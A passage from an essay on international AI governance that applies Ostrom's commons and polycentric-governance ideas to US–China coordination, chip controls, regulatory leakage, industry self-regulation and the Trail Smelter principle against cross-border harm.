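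In other ways, states are worse placed than villagers. A Valencian farmer could see his neighbour's irrigation gate, but neither government can see inside the other's data centres without inspections that do not yet exist. The villagers also had a state that protected their land from armed outsiders, even if it ignored their canals.

States also find it harder to use graduated sanctions. A farmer who paid his fine was back in good standing. The United States, however, already withholds its best chips from China for military and commercial reasons, so it cannot threaten to withhold them if a Chinese developer behaves recklessly. It could offer to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, but Bessent has described American technological leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which makes such an offer unlikely.

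### When one holdout is enough

A few powerful states can control most of the risk when the danger comes from the most advanced models. If the American and Chinese governments both enforced a limit, a developer elsewhere that was two years behind would add little danger until it caught up. The two governments could also slow its progress by restricting its access to chips, because only a few companies, in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

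Their agreement would do less against many separate risks. If it cut each of the five developers' yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, their combined risk would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. A sixth developer in a third country, with a 10% risk, would raise the total to 10.4%. A country might welcome such a developer because everyone else had become strict. Controlling chips would also become less effective as developers learned to reach the same capability with less computing power.

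The two leading powers sensibly could agree first, then make access to chips and markets depend on accepting the same limits. This would be fast, but Nigeria and most other countries would have no part in writing rules their companies would have to follow. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* warns that a global regime that undermines the conditions for local cooperation is unlikely to last. An AI agreement that forced the European Union or California to weaken its own rules would have this fault.

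### Acting before there is a treaty

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres of authority act and adjust to one another. She thought they should act without waiting for a global agreement. Decisions at every level cause emissions, and cutting emissions brings some benefits at every level too. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. Many small efforts also let people compare policies and build the trust that a treaty would need.

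The argument applies well to AI precautions that protect whoever takes them. A company that guards its models' weights keeps its secrets, and a country that makes its hospitals harder to hack is safer wherever the attack comes from. Neither has to wait for China and the United States to agree. The argument applies less well to a long pause, because the company or country that pauses loses customers and influence, while most of the added safety goes to other people.

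Ostrom acknowledged that action in only some places can move a problem elsewhere, which economists call leakage. A factory may leave a country that taxes carbon and emit just as much in one that doesn't. With AI, leakage could increase the total risk. Suppose a country's rules halve the risk from developers that stay, but developers that leave to escape them become three times as dangerous as they were. If all the developers were equally risky at the start, the rules reduce the total risk only if fewer than one in five leaves.

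A frontier developer is hard to relocate because it needs huge data centres, scarce engineers and access to rich customers. Leakage is more likely to happen through customers and investment moving to a rival. If the danger depends on the leading model, an American pause would help only until Chinese developers, who were some months behind in December 2026, caught up. That time could still be valuable for testing and defence, but it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted.

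Leakage is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak one to security rules, incident reports or a few weeks of testing. Governments can reduce leakage by applying their rules to every model sold in their market, as the European Union does, though such rules do not cover a foreign developer that uses its model only internally.

### When recognition becomes a licence

Ostrom defended the right of communities to organise, but those communities could not do major harm to outsiders, so recognising their rules mostly let them decide how to share their own losses. Accepting Johnson's claim that AI companies can regulate themselves would mean giving them similar recognition, even though 95% of the loss in the five-developer example falls on other people.

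Recognising a group's right to make its own rules allows it to impose harm on others if it can lower the protection of people who have no say in those rules and no way to challenge them. Developers should be free to set stricter limits than the law requires, choose how to meet those limits, and share lessons from failures, but they should not be free to set the minimum. The same distinction supports Trahan's federal floor for the American states.

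It also applies to national governments. Gao thinks China should find its own balance between progress and safety, and Trump rejects global rules that might constrain American companies. Each would be choosing a level of risk for the rest of the world. International law already has a principle against this. After fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another.

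The tribunal could hear the case only because both governments had agreed. It awarded damages for harm that farmers had survived and ordered controls on the smelter to prevent more. For AI, the controls would have to be in place before any harm occurred. Poorer countries might reasonably fear that the leading powers would use such controls to keep advanced AI for themselves, so the common minimum should cover only the steps that could endanger people abroad. Countries without a frontier developer should help decide which steps those are.
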